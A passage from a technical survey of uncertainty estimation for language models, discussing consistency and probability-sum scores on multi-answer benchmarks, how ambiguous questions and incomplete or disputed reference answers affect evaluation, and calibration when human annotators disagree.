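Suppose a model knows all three judges from *Britain's Got Talent* and, when asked to name one, picks each a third of the time. Its consistency, the probability that two samples agree, is then 0.33. When asked for all three, it gives the same list every time, so its consistency is 1. A model that knows only Cowell names him every time when asked for one judge, but adds different guesses on different attempts when asked for three. Consistency is therefore higher for the less informed model on the first task and for the better informed model on the second.

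This requires a measure that compares the contents of the lists. Yang and colleagues call their similarity function an exact match, but also mention the rate of overlap across answers. One of their published examples suggests that they used overlap. It reports a consistency of 0.79 for five lists sampled for a mathematics question: (4, 5), (4, 5, 6, 7), (3, 4, 5), (4, 5) and (4, 5, 6). Exact matching of whole lists would have given 0.1, because only one of the ten pairs is identical.

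The data fit this explanation. For Llama-3-8B on MAQA, the fitted line for consistency is nearly flat, rising by 0.003 with each additional answer. On MACE, consistency falls as answers are added for almost every model, though unevenly. The highest token probability on MAQA also falls as answers are added, as expected if the probability is split among the possible next answers but the finished lists still contain much the same answers.

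Part of the disagreement, however, comes from comparing different figures. The consistency result of 78.1 on MAQA covers only multi-answer questions, and MACE has no equivalent. The pooled results are closer. Averaged over five models, consistency falls by 1.9 points when Yang and colleagues add MAQA to the single-answer questions, compared with 4.9 points for Llama-3.1-70B on MACE. On world knowledge, the closest match in subject, Llama-3-8B loses 0.6 points with lists, while Llama-3.1-8B loses 4.5 points on MACE.

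GPT-4 is an exception. On world knowledge, its consistency has an AUROC of 78.9 for single-answer questions and 77.4 for lists, but 71.3 for both together. A pooled AUROC is a weighted average over pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups, so the AUROC for pairs from different groups must be below 71.3. Asking for lists therefore doesn't prevent the pooling problem, perhaps because the overlap between two lists and the agreement between two short answers are on different scales.

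The two tasks probably explain much of the difference, but the comparison isn't controlled. The benchmarks also use different models, numbers of samples and methods of labelling responses. MAQA's rule accepts a list with a few errors, and its mathematics questions have an average consistency AUROC above 90, which raises the overall figure. Neither paper asks the same questions both ways. A later section describes controlled question triplets, which hold more of these differences constant.

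### Adding up the probabilities

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), which adds up the probabilities of all the answers that a model considers likely. As with semantic entropy, the method samples several responses and groups those with the same meaning. The score of a group *C* is the sum of the probabilities of its responses:

P(C) = Σ p(s), over all responses *s* in *C*

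The confidence is the sum over all groups whose score exceeds a threshold τ:

SCA = Σ P(C), over all groups with P(C) > τ

In the headache example, acetaminophen and ibuprofen would both add to the total instead of competing. When τ is 0, every group counts, so the grouping has no effect and SCA is the sum of the probabilities of all the samples.

On the full mix, SCA has an AUROC of 76.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 75.3 for consistency, the best of the 15 existing methods. Setting the threshold τ to 0 gives the same result as tuning it on held-out questions. With τ at 0, SCA scores 80.5 on single-answer questions, so it gains on the mix without doing worse on those questions. It also leads on the full mix for five of the six models on which Wang and colleagues tested it. The exception is Qwen2.5-32B, where SCA scores 73.8 and P(True) scores 77.0. SCA also scored lower than consistency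 on 500 questions from Natural Questions, with 75.6 compared with 78.0.

The formula doesn't fully match the idea behind it, because repeated samples are counted each time they occur. Suppose a model always words a given answer the same way. If it is certain of one answer, all 20 samples have a probability of 1, and SCA is 20. If it splits its probability evenly over six correct answers, each sample has a probability of 1/6, and SCA is 20/6, or about 3.3. The score is one sixth as high, as with consistency. Counting each different answer once would give a total of 1 in both cases.

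SCA with τ at 0 is 20 times the average probability of a sampled response. Its advantage over consistency may come from the finer detail in token probabilities, since consistency is a share of 20 samples and can take only a few values. Wang and colleagues don't report how the average SCA score changes with the number of answers, which would show whether the method removes the split. The score can exceed 1, so it needs rescaling before it can be used as a probability of being right.

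Two variants produce ordinary proportions. One divides each group's score by the total, and the other uses the share of samples in each group. With τ at 0, both have an AUROC of exactly 50, because the proportions always add up to 1, so every question gets the same confidence. With tuned thresholds, they reach 70.5 and 73.0 on the full mix, lower than plain consistency.

Even if the sum worked as intended, it would give every answer to a question the same score, as semantic entropy does. If the two wrong samples in the headache example recommended an antibiotic, a user who received one of them would see the same SCA score as a user told to take ibuprofen. The MACE experiments can't reveal this weakness because they score only one answer per question.

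A question-level score needs a question-level target. *Position* (2026) describes one for models that estimate their performance before answering. The researcher samples *N* answers, gives each a correctness label *a*, and uses the average

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

as the target. For both headache questions this is 18/20, or 0.9, whether or not the right answers agree with each other. A forecast of 0.9 would help a system decide whether to let the model answer at all. It would not help the user who has already received the antibiotic recommendation, for whom a check of that particular answer, such as P(True), is more relevant.

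### Incomplete reference lists

All of these tests assume that the reference list contains every correct answer. If a correct answer is missing, a model that gives it is marked wrong, and these labelling errors are more common for questions with more correct answers. An incomplete list can therefore make a method look worse on multi-answer questions for reasons unrelated to its scores.

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of six-answer questions correctly, and its uncertainty scores separate right from wrong perfectly. The reference lists contain only four of the six answers, and the model gives all six equally often. A third of its right answers then count as wrong. Of 100 responses, 40 have the label "right" and 60 have the label "wrong", but 20 of those 60 are really right and have the same range of scores as the 40. Comparisons with those 20 come out correctly only half the time, so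 the AUROC is

(40 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.83

instead of 1. For lists, the same gap rewards incomplete responses. A model that gives all six correct answers has a precision of 4/6, or 0.67, while a model that gives only the four in the reference has a precision and recall of 1.

Wang and colleagues went to considerable trouble to avoid this. They took their facts from Wikidata, where entries are often missing, and discarded 92.4% of the data with automatic filters. For example, they kept only awards with one winner a year and an unbroken yearly record, and only rivers and languages linked to six countries or fewer. Human experts then checked the remaining entries and removed another 19% of the subjects. (One of the paper's own illustrations, the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, had two winners and wouldn't pass the filter for awards.)

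Yang and colleagues relied on agreement among three researchers for the questions that GPT-4-turbo had rewritten, and acknowledge that some noise may remain. They also wanted to exclude rewritten questions whose answers change over time, but one of the long-list questions asks for the members of the Commonwealth of Nations, which Gabon and Togo joined in 2022. If the reference list were older than that, a model would be penalised for correctly including them.

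Strict filtering also limits which questions the results cover. MACE excludes questions with open-ended lists, such as the one about desert animals, because nobody can write down every correct answer. These may be the questions on which models split their probability among answers the most. Using a judge that checks whether an answer is true, instead of whether it is on the list, could make it possible to include them, but the judge would make some mistakes. Even a complete list treats all correct answers equally, whereas MAQA*, a later version of MAQA described in the section on uncertain reference answers, assigns each answer a probability.

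## Questions that can be read in more than one way

An underspecified question has more than one reading, each with its own answer. An example is "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", which someone typed into Google. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Any correct answer is useful to someone who asks for the name of a desert animal, but a person asking about the film probably wants one of these dates and could be misled by the other. Researchers therefore have to decide which readings count when they mark a response.

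### How AmbigQA pairs readings with answers

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, took 14,042 questions, including this one, from Natural Questions and paid people to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When these annotators found several answers, they gave each one its own version of the question, edited as little as possible so that only that answer fits. The version that ends "come out at the Odeon Leicester Square?" goes with 4 November, and the one that ends "come out in cinemas?" goes with 16 November. (The dataset's official name is AmbigNQ, but later papers mostly call it AmbigQA.)

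Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by type of ambiguity, with some in more than one category. The most common problem, in 39%, was that it was unclear which event the question meant. For example, a couple in a television series marry informally in one season and legally in another. In 23%, a name could refer to more than one person or thing. "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" could be about either of two American football players, a father and son. In 13%, the answer depended on when the question was asked, as with a question about "the new family guy season". For these, the annotators listed at most the three latest events before 2018, so the date of a newer season doesn't match any reference answer.

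Annotators found more than one reading for 47% of the training questions, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Each training question had one annotator, while the others had two and a reviewer, so the share depends partly on how hard people look. The test set also contains more difficult questions. Many ambiguities become apparent only after some research. Few people who ask about the film, for example, would know that it had a separate premiere. When Min and colleagues compared the answer lists of two annotators, the F1 score was only 60.8. The reviewed lists matched the researchers' own much more closely, with an F1 of 89.0 on a sample of 50.

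### Unclear questions in ordinary benchmarks

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify questions from four benchmarks as fully specified or underspecified. It classified as underspecified 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts. The question in the paper's title, which comes from Natural Questions, doesn't specify the championship, the year or the meaning of "richest". The reference answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

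These percentages are rough. The classifier had an accuracy of 71% on 855 labelled questions and 77% on 150 that an expert had checked. Even if every question in TriviaQA were clear, the classifier would produce the TriviaQA figure if it wrongly flagged 16% of clear questions. It also misses some underspecified questions, so the true share could be higher or lower. In one published decision, it seems to confuse unclear wording with disputed facts: it cites differing historical accounts as the reason for flagging a FRAMES question about the disease that killed the father of a composer born in 1811.

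Staliūnaitė and colleagues relabelled TriviaQA with a similar procedure, and their results imply that far more questions were labelled ambiguous than the 16% they report. Qwen3-14B answered 75.9% of the clear questions correctly, 67.5% of the ambiguous ones and 71.9% overall, which is possible only if about 48% of the questions were labelled ambiguous. The results for their other four models imply almost the same share. Labels for TriviaQA therefore depend heavily on who, or which model, assigns them.

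GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the flagged questions in all four benchmarks. To test whether unclear wording was the cause, Yunchong Huang and colleagues had each model answer flagged questions that the other had rewritten. GPT-4o's word-overlap F1 rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on Natural Questions and from 75.8% to 83.6% on TriviaQA. Gemini's F1 fell slightly on TriviaQA, from 76.0% to 74.4%, although a language model judge rated its answers to the rewritten questions higher.

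The rewriting model had access to the reference answer, so it could choose whichever reading made that answer correct and add details that pointed to it. Yunchong Huang and colleagues therefore describe the gains as an upper bound. They found that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a detail such as a year can make a question easier without repeating any part of the answer.

### Five rules for marking one response

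Suppose a model answers the Harry Potter question with "4 November 2001", but the person asking wanted to know when the film reached cinemas. Of ten sampled answers, six give 4 November and four give 16 November, so the semantic entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. The label depends on the acceptance rule:

| Acceptance rule | Label for "4 November 2001" | What the rule rewards |
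|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer to any reading | Right | Choosing a reading and answering it correctly |
| Accept only the asker's reading | Wrong | Guessing what the asker meant |
| Require every reading | Wrong | Finding all the readings and answering each one |
| Require a request for clarification | Wrong | Noticing the ambiguity and asking about it |
| Drop the question | None | Nothing, since the response isn't scored |

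The uncertainty score is 0.67 each time. It counts against the method under the first rule and in its favour under the next three.

Accepting any reading is the easiest rule to apply. Staliūnaitė and colleagues apply it by comparing a response with each reference answer and keeping the highest score. However, the rule can accept false statements. If a response gives 4 November as the date the film reached cinemas, the date matches a reference answer, even though it is the date of the premiere. Min and colleagues avoid this with stricter scores. The model has to write out its reading as well as its answer, and the score for a correct date depends on how closely that reading matches the one in the dataset.

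Accepting only the asker's reading is closest to what matters to the user, but benchmarks rarely record what the asker meant. Under this rule, if 70% of people who ask the question mean the cinema release, a model that gives only one date can be right at most 70% of the time, even if it has learned both. A confidence of 0.7 in the cinema date would then be well calibrated, although the only uncertainty is about which release the asker meant. This calculation needs a probability for each reading, which AmbigQA doesn't have. AmbigQA*, described in the next section, adds probabilities for the answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each reading in turn as the one the asker meant, which gives an unusual reading as much weight as an obvious one.

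If a response has to cover every reading, the researcher can also give partial credit. "4 November 2001" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. Min and colleagues score lists of answers this way, and ASQA applies the same idea to long answers that should explain the different readings. Requiring every reading suits someone exploring a subject better than someone who wanted one date and gets six. Even a careful response can lose credit for leaving out a reading that hardly anyone would have in mind.

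Two datasets support the fourth rule. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question that a model might ask. *CLAM* (2022) has 200 pairs of ambiguous and clear questions based on TriviaQA, and the model should ask only about the ambiguous ones. Without the clear questions, a model could get full marks by always asking for clarification. The rule may leave few responses with the label "right", because language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026).

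Some clarifying questions are hard to grade. In response to "What's the weather like?", a model can ask for little except more detail, so a thoughtful request looks much like a stock phrase. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) excludes such obviously incomplete questions from its scoring of response quality, along with clear questions that have an unlimited number of answers.

Dropping ambiguous questions gives cleaner labels for the rest, but the results no longer measure how a method handles ambiguity. Users will still ask ambiguous questions, and a system can't drop them without first detecting them. The results also depend on the accuracy of the ambiguity labels, which is doubtful for TriviaQA.

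### Doubt about meaning and doubt about the answer

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, made an early attempt to separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. They write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as a sum over the possible readings *d*:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q)

P(d | q) represents uncertainty about what the question means, and P(a | d) represents uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is clear. Suppose one model gives the correct Harry Potter date for each reading, but assigns a probability of 0.6 to the premiere reading and 0.4 to the cinema reading. A second model assigns 0.6 to 4 November and 0.4 to 16 November under either reading. Both models produce the same distribution of answers, so no score based only on that distribution can distinguish them. Clarifying the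 question would resolve the first model's uncertainty, but the second model would still need information about the dates.

Cole and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model, state how it interpreted each question before answering. Their prompt contained six worked examples, three of which paired an ambiguous question with a clearer version. Their confidence score, which they call repetition, was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. Repetition is a form of consistency that compares only the final answers, so it doesn't identify the source of the uncertainty.

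Cole and colleagues compared repetition with likelihood, the sequence probability of the answer. On Natural Questions they kept only the questions that AmbigQA labels as clear, an example of the fifth rule. Likelihood had a slightly higher AUROC there, at 0.843 against 0.830. On TriviaQA repetition was ahead, at 0.844 against 0.826, and they suggest this might be because they hadn't removed the ambiguous questions from that dataset. Repetition was better calibrated on both datasets, with a calibration error of 0.052 against 0.205 on TriviaQA. They report that repetition's advantage was larger on ambiguous questions.

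This result is compatible with the later finding that consistency becomes less reliable when questions are ambiguous. Cole and colleagues compared repetition with likelihood on the same questions. Repetition can do better than likelihood on ambiguous questions and still do worse on them than on clear ones.

They had much less success predicting whether a question was ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous, so labelling every question "ambiguous" would have been almost as accurate. One reason they suggest is that all questions may be somewhat ambiguous.

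### Adding ambiguity to error prediction

Staliūnaitė and colleagues asked whether information about ambiguity can help predict errors. They tested five language models on AmbigQA, TriviaQA and NCQA, the small set of yes/no questions that includes the one about the Dark Ages. They collected one answer at temperature 0 and ten random samples from each model, and computed six uncertainty scores from these. As a baseline, they trained a small neural network to use one or more of the scores to predict whether the answer was wrong.

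For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the semantic entropy baseline had a PRR of 0.538 on clear questions and 0.296 on ambiguous ones. The two groups may differ in subject and difficulty as well as ambiguity. Qwen3-14B answered 49.7% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 54.8% of the clear ones, even though a response to an ambiguous question counted as correct if it matched the answer to any reading. The controlled question triplets in a later section reduce such differences.

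Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a second network to estimate *â*, the probability that a question is ambiguous. Its AUROC was 0.69–0.73 on AmbigQA, 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.61–0.65 on NCQA.

The gated model has one error predictor for clear questions, E_u, and another for ambiguous questions, E_a. It combines their outputs:

*ĉ* = (1 − *â*) E_u(x) + *â* E_a(x)

Here *x* stands for the uncertainty scores. If *â* is 0.7, the ambiguous-question predictor gets 70% of the weight. That predictor can learn, for example, that high entropy is a weaker sign of error on ambiguous questions.

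The selective model keeps a single error predictor and adjusts its output according to the ambiguity:

R = −*ĉ* + λ*â*

The system rejects the answers with the highest R first, and *ĉ* is higher for answers that look correct. A positive λ makes the system more likely to reject answers to ambiguous questions, and a negative λ makes it less likely.

Each model also has a version that replaces the estimate with the true ambiguity label. These are the PRR values for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA:

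| Scores used | Baseline | Gated, estimated | Gated, true label | Selective, estimated | Selective, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.508 | 0.446 |
| Highest sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.478 |
| All six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.562 | 0.537 |

Semantic entropy gains 0.092 from an estimated probability that the question is ambiguous, but only 0.050 from the true yes-or-no label. This is surprising if the gain comes from knowing which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the probability is more informative because some questions are more ambiguous than others, which a yes-or-no label can't show.

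Another possible explanation is that the ambiguity estimate contains information about errors. Using the true label leaves the PRR within the clear and ambiguous groups almost unchanged, so the whole gain comes from changing how the two groups rank against each other. Using the estimate also improves the selective model's PRR within each group, from 0.538 to 0.589 on clear questions and from 0.296 to 0.371 on ambiguous ones.

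That extra information may come from the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer. The paper describes the ambiguity network's inputs somewhat inconsistently, but the network's accuracy suggests that they include hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.72, similar to the 0.71 to 0.73 reached with hidden states alone, while no single uncertainty score exceeded 0.55. Earlier work showed that hidden states can also be used to detect errors. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the baseline the same hidden states without any ambiguity labels.

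When the baseline uses all six scores, the gated model with estimated ambiguity adds only 0.016. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their training settings on the AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions that they used for the final results, which they acknowledge may make the scores too optimistic.

### Yes/no questions that accept both answers

The largest gains came on NCQA, where the true ambiguity label raised the PRR of Qwen3-14B from 0.499 to 0.967 in the gated model with all six scores. NCQA's ambiguous questions, like the one about the Dark Ages, are clearly worded but have conflicting evidence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept either "yes" or "no" as correct, so all five models had an accuracy of 1.000 on these questions.

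The accuracies show how much of the gain this rule explains. Qwen3-14B was right on 92 of the 100 test questions overall and on 55.6% of those with only one accepted answer. This means that 82 questions accept both answers and 18 accept only one, and all eight errors are among the 18. Suppose a system rejects those 18 questions first, in random order, and ignores the uncertainty scores completely. Using the whole rejection curve, random rejection gives an average accuracy of 0.920, a perfect ordering gives 0.996, and the ambiguity label alone gives 0.992:

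PRR = (0.992 − 0.920) / (0.996 − 0.920) ≈ 0.94

The label alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the published 0.967. The uncertainty scores could help only by ranking the 18 questions on which an error was possible. On those questions, the gated model with the true label had a lower PRR than the baseline (0.264 compared with 0.641), even though its overall PRR was almost twice as high.

A different acceptance rule would reverse the result. If a response had to give both sides of a contested question and the model always chose one, all 82 contested questions would count as wrong. Rejecting the contested questions first would then give a PRR of about 0.75, and rejecting the other 18 first would give about −0.40. If the researchers dropped the contested questions, every remaining question would have the same label, so the label couldn't help decide which to reject first.

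Staliūnaitė and colleagues recognise that the contested questions are easy because both answers count as correct. They also advise caution because the training set had only 234 questions. The results with estimated ambiguity support this advice. With semantic entropy, the gated model raised the PRR from 0.086 to 0.533, but the selective model lowered it to −0.545.

### Detecting ambiguity through clarifications

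All of these tests measure whether uncertainty predicts errors. Researchers can also test whether an uncertainty score is higher for questions labelled ambiguous than for those labelled clear. This requires no acceptance rule, since nobody marks the answers. A system could use such a score to decide when to ask the user what they meant.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) look for signs of ambiguity in a model's sampled answers. When the model is asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some responses give Robert Borden and mention that he served until July, while others give Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July. A second language model reads the responses and classifies the disagreement as coming from the question, a gap in the first model's knowledge, or both. In this example it comes from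 the question, because the facts in the responses are consistent but the answers depend on different readings of "in 1920".

Nan and colleagues consider AmbigQA's labels too subjective to use as the target, partly because a question that people find ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model. Instead, they check whether the entropy of the model's answers falls when they clarify the question. They report a large fall when their method attributes the uncertainty to ambiguity and little change when it attributes the uncertainty to missing knowledge. This check tests whether the method correctly explains why the model's answers differ, but it can't reveal ambiguous questions that the model always reads the same way.

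#### Comparing answers across clarifications

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, start from the question instead. A language model writes several clarified versions of it, and the model under test answers each version several times. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, describe how this divides the uncertainty into two parts:

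H(Y | X) = E[H(Y | X, C)] + I(Y; C | X)

Y is the answer, X is the question and C is the clarification. The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains after a clarification, and Hou and colleagues treat it as epistemic uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, which is large when different clarifications lead to different answers, and they treat it as aleatoric uncertainty. This reverses the classical roles, because the mutual information here is computed over versions of the question instead of versions of the model.

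This can distinguish the two models in the Harry Potter example. Both start with an entropy of 0.67. The model that knows the dates gives a single answer to each clarified question, so no entropy remains and all 0.67 is aleatoric. The model that doesn't know which date is which still has an entropy of 0.67 after any clarification, so all of its uncertainty is epistemic.

The division is less suitable for questions with several correct answers. "Can you name an animal that lives in the desert?" has only one reading, so clarifying it doesn't change the spread of answers. The method would count this spread as epistemic, even if the model correctly assigns high confidence to every animal it names.

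Walha and colleagues keep the same procedure but replace ordinary entropy, which treats two answers as either the same or different. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, calculate the similarity of every pair, divide the resulting matrix by the number of answers, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers have nothing in common, 0.56 if their similarity is 0.5 and 0 if they are identical. An answer that differs only slightly from the others therefore adds little to the measured uncertainty.

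#### Why answers may be unnecessary

Nahum and colleagues argue that researchers should measure ambiguity from the clarifications alone. They support this with three propositions about methods that use the answers.

First, answers can be redundant. If the model is certain of one answer for each reading, and those answers all differ, then the spread of answers is the same as the spread of readings. For example, the answers and readings of the model that knows both Harry Potter dates each have an entropy of 0.67.

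Clarification ensembling can also miss ambiguity. If the model gives the same distribution of answers for every reading of a question, the aleatoric estimate is zero, however many readings there are. This happens with the model that can't tell which date is which. The method correctly attributes the model's uncertainty to missing knowledge, but it fails as a test for ambiguity because the question still has two readings.

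Third, a model's answers can make a question seem ambiguous when it is not. For example, "When did the film reach cinemas?" and "What was the film's cinema release date?" have the same meaning. If a model answers them differently, the estimate of ambiguity is positive even though the question has only one reading.

The second proposition doesn't always describe a mistake. One AmbigQA question is about who owns the rights to Popeye. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found four readings, including the rights to the comic strips and the trademark, and gave the same owner for each. AmbigQA labels the question as clear, which is correct for someone who only wants the owner's name. Nahum and colleagues reply that the differences could matter later in a conversation. But a detector that flags the question would lead to an unnecessary request for clarification now.

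Their method has a language model write the clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. An optional step estimates how likely each reading is. For example, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to American, Canadian or Australian money. The entropy is 1.10 if the three readings are weighted equally, and 0.39 if the American reading has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each.

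#### How well clarifications reveal ambiguity

Nahum and colleagues compared the methods on AmbigQA, on Ambiguous VQA (questions about images) and on AMBROSIA, where the model turns a question into a database query. All methods in the main comparison used the same clarifications. These are the average AUROC values, multiplied by 100, for detecting ambiguous questions:

| Method | AmbigQA | Ambiguous VQA | AMBROSIA | Average |
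|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification ensembling | 66.72 | 58.39 | 57.43 | 60.85 |
| Clarifications only, with likelihoods | 66.97 | 60.54 | 62.52 | 63.34 |

The overall gain of 2.5 points comes mainly from AMBROSIA. On AmbigQA the methods are nearly equal, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 clarification ensembling is slightly ahead. This fits the propositions. AmbigQA's answers are mostly names, dates and numbers, so different readings usually lead to different answers and the two estimates are similar. AMBROSIA's answers are database queries, which can take many correct forms, so they vary even when the reading is the same. Leaving out the likelihoods barely changes the overall average, which is 63.38.

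An AUROC of 63 is still fairly close to chance. The score is low partly because the model often finds more than one reading of a question labelled as clear. On AmbigQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote at least one clarification for 59% of these questions. Some of them may be ambiguous in ways the annotators missed, and the AUROC would count the model's clarifications of those questions as errors.

The clearer advantage of the method with likelihoods is that it generates fewer tokens. It averages 157 per question on AmbigQA, compared with 645 for clarification ensembling. On AMBROSIA it averages 196, compared with 5,073, because the model doesn't have to write database queries.

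Nahum and colleagues also argue that their estimate depends less on what the model knows. When they kept the clarifications fixed and used a smaller model to answer them, the AUROC of the answer-based methods on AmbigQA fell by up to 4.2 points. This is good evidence that the model's knowledge affects those estimates. Their other evidence is weaker. In 62% of settings, replacing the answer-based estimate of aleatoric uncertainty with their own significantly reduced the correlation with epistemic uncertainty. They assume that the two should be independent, but ambiguous questions may also tend to be harder, as they were for the models that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested. A good estimate of ambiguity would then correlate somewhat with missing knowledge, so a lower correlation, which random noise could also produce, doesn't show that an estimate is better.

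Finally, they tested whether the scores help a system decide when to ask for clarification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered AmbigQA questions, and a response counted as right only if it matched the intended reading. The system asked for clarification when the uncertainty score passed a threshold. They chose this threshold on separate questions so that at least 70% of the requests would be about ambiguous questions.

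| When the system asks | Share of questions with a request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 65.9% |
| When clarification ensembling gives a high score | 6.1% | 67.7% |
| When the clarification-only score (without likelihoods) is high | 13.3% | 68.3% |
| Always | 100% | 74.0% |

The clarification-only score had the highest accuracy of the methods that ask selectively, but it led to more than twice as many clarification requests as clarification ensembling. Per 100 questions, it gained 2.4 correct answers from about 13 requests, while clarification ensembling gained 1.8 from about 6. If each request annoys the user, clarification ensembling may be the better choice. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that both methods ask equally often.

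## When the reference answer is itself uncertain

A question can be clear and still lack a reliable answer key. Dermatologists may give different diagnoses for the same rash, and two biographies may give different birth dates for the same person. Even when several answers are all correct, a researcher may want to know how probable each one should be, and can estimate this by counting how often each appears in a large body of text. In all these cases, the target can be an answer distribution, which gives a probability for every possible answer, instead of a single label.

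The probabilities mean different things depending on where they come from. If 60 of 100 people find a comment offensive, 0.6 describes how people react to it, and more research wouldn't turn it into 0 or 1. If seven websites say that someone was born in 1958 and three say 1959, at most one of those years is right, and 0.7 describes the researcher's uncertainty. If 67% of the Wikipedia passages that name a princess in the film *Frozen* name Elsa and the rest name Anna, both names are correct, and 0.67 describes how often writers mention Elsa.

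### Sixty annotators out of a hundred

Suppose 100 annotators label each of 1,000 comments, and on every comment 60 choose A and 40 choose B. A model gives A a probability of 0.6 each time. If the researcher uses the majority vote as the reference, the model's accuracy is 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.4. To remove this error, the model would have to give A a probability of 1, even though 40% of the annotators chose B. If the researcher instead uses the label of one randomly drawn annotator for each comment, the model's accuracy is about 0.6, so its calibration error is about 0.

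In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make the general version of this argument for classification, where a model chooses from a fixed set of labels. They tested it on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judge whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An oracle that reports the exact shares of the votes has an accuracy of 1 but a calibration error of 0.25, because the majority label gets 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a neural network trained for this task, has an accuracy of 0.74 but a calibration error of only 0.14. The usual metric therefore gives a better score to a model that often picks the wrong label than to one that reproduces the votes exactly. The effect would be smaller on most datasets, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which earlier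 annotators had disagreed.

Comparing a model with randomly drawn annotators tests its calibration on average, but can hide errors on individual items. Suppose 90% of people choose A on half of the comments and 30% choose it on the other half. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 on every comment is calibrated on average, although it is off by 0.3 each time. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model's distribution with the annotators' on each item. They check whether the labels have the same order of probability in both distributions, take the difference between the two entropies, and calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

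If the annotators' shares for three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two models with the same distance can be wrong in different ways:

| Model's probabilities | Same order as the annotators? | Model entropy minus annotator entropy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | Yes | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | No | 0 | 0.30 |

The first model is overconfident but has the right order. The second has the right amount of uncertainty but prefers the wrong label.

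Temperature scaling, a popular correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme (or more extreme) by the same rule, looks less effective under these measures. It cut RoBERTa's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the annotators' distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Because it uses one setting for the whole dataset, it can't make the model less sure only where people disagree. It reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number that matched the annotators almost perfectly.

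Baan and colleagues built two artificial classifiers, each from 20 of the 100 votes on every item, to find out how much error is unavoidable. The two classifiers' error distributions were nearly the same, with a divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's error distribution had a divergence from the first classifier's of 0.688 before temperature scaling and 0.611 after it. The comparison slightly favors the artificial classifiers because the 20 votes used to build each one are also part of the reference.

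With few annotators, the total variation distance can reward overconfidence. Suppose each comment in the 60–40 example has only one annotator. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has a distance of 0.4 when the annotator chooses A and 0.6 when the annotator chooses B, which averages 0.48. A model that gives A a probability of 1 averages only 0.40. Baan and colleagues describe their measure as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities, but this holds only when the votes give a good estimate of the true shares. The sum of squared differences avoids this problem, averaging 0.48 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

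#### Recent work with several annotators

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict how severe a case of cyberbullying is, using 9,553 comments with five human labels each. On a comment that split the annotators two to three, a temperature-scaled baseline put most of its probability on one label, whereas a model trained on the distribution of labels gave probabilities close to that split. The model trained on distributions also did better on squared error, log score and total variation when both models had the same calibration step. But five labels are a rough guide to what people in general would say. If 80% of people would choose A, five annotators will still split three to two in favour of A about a fifth of the time.

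Language models that label text without special training seem to be worse at matching human disagreement than at picking the most common label. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states this result for emotions in its title. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) found that the models' label distributions only partly match human ones and that the match varies between models.

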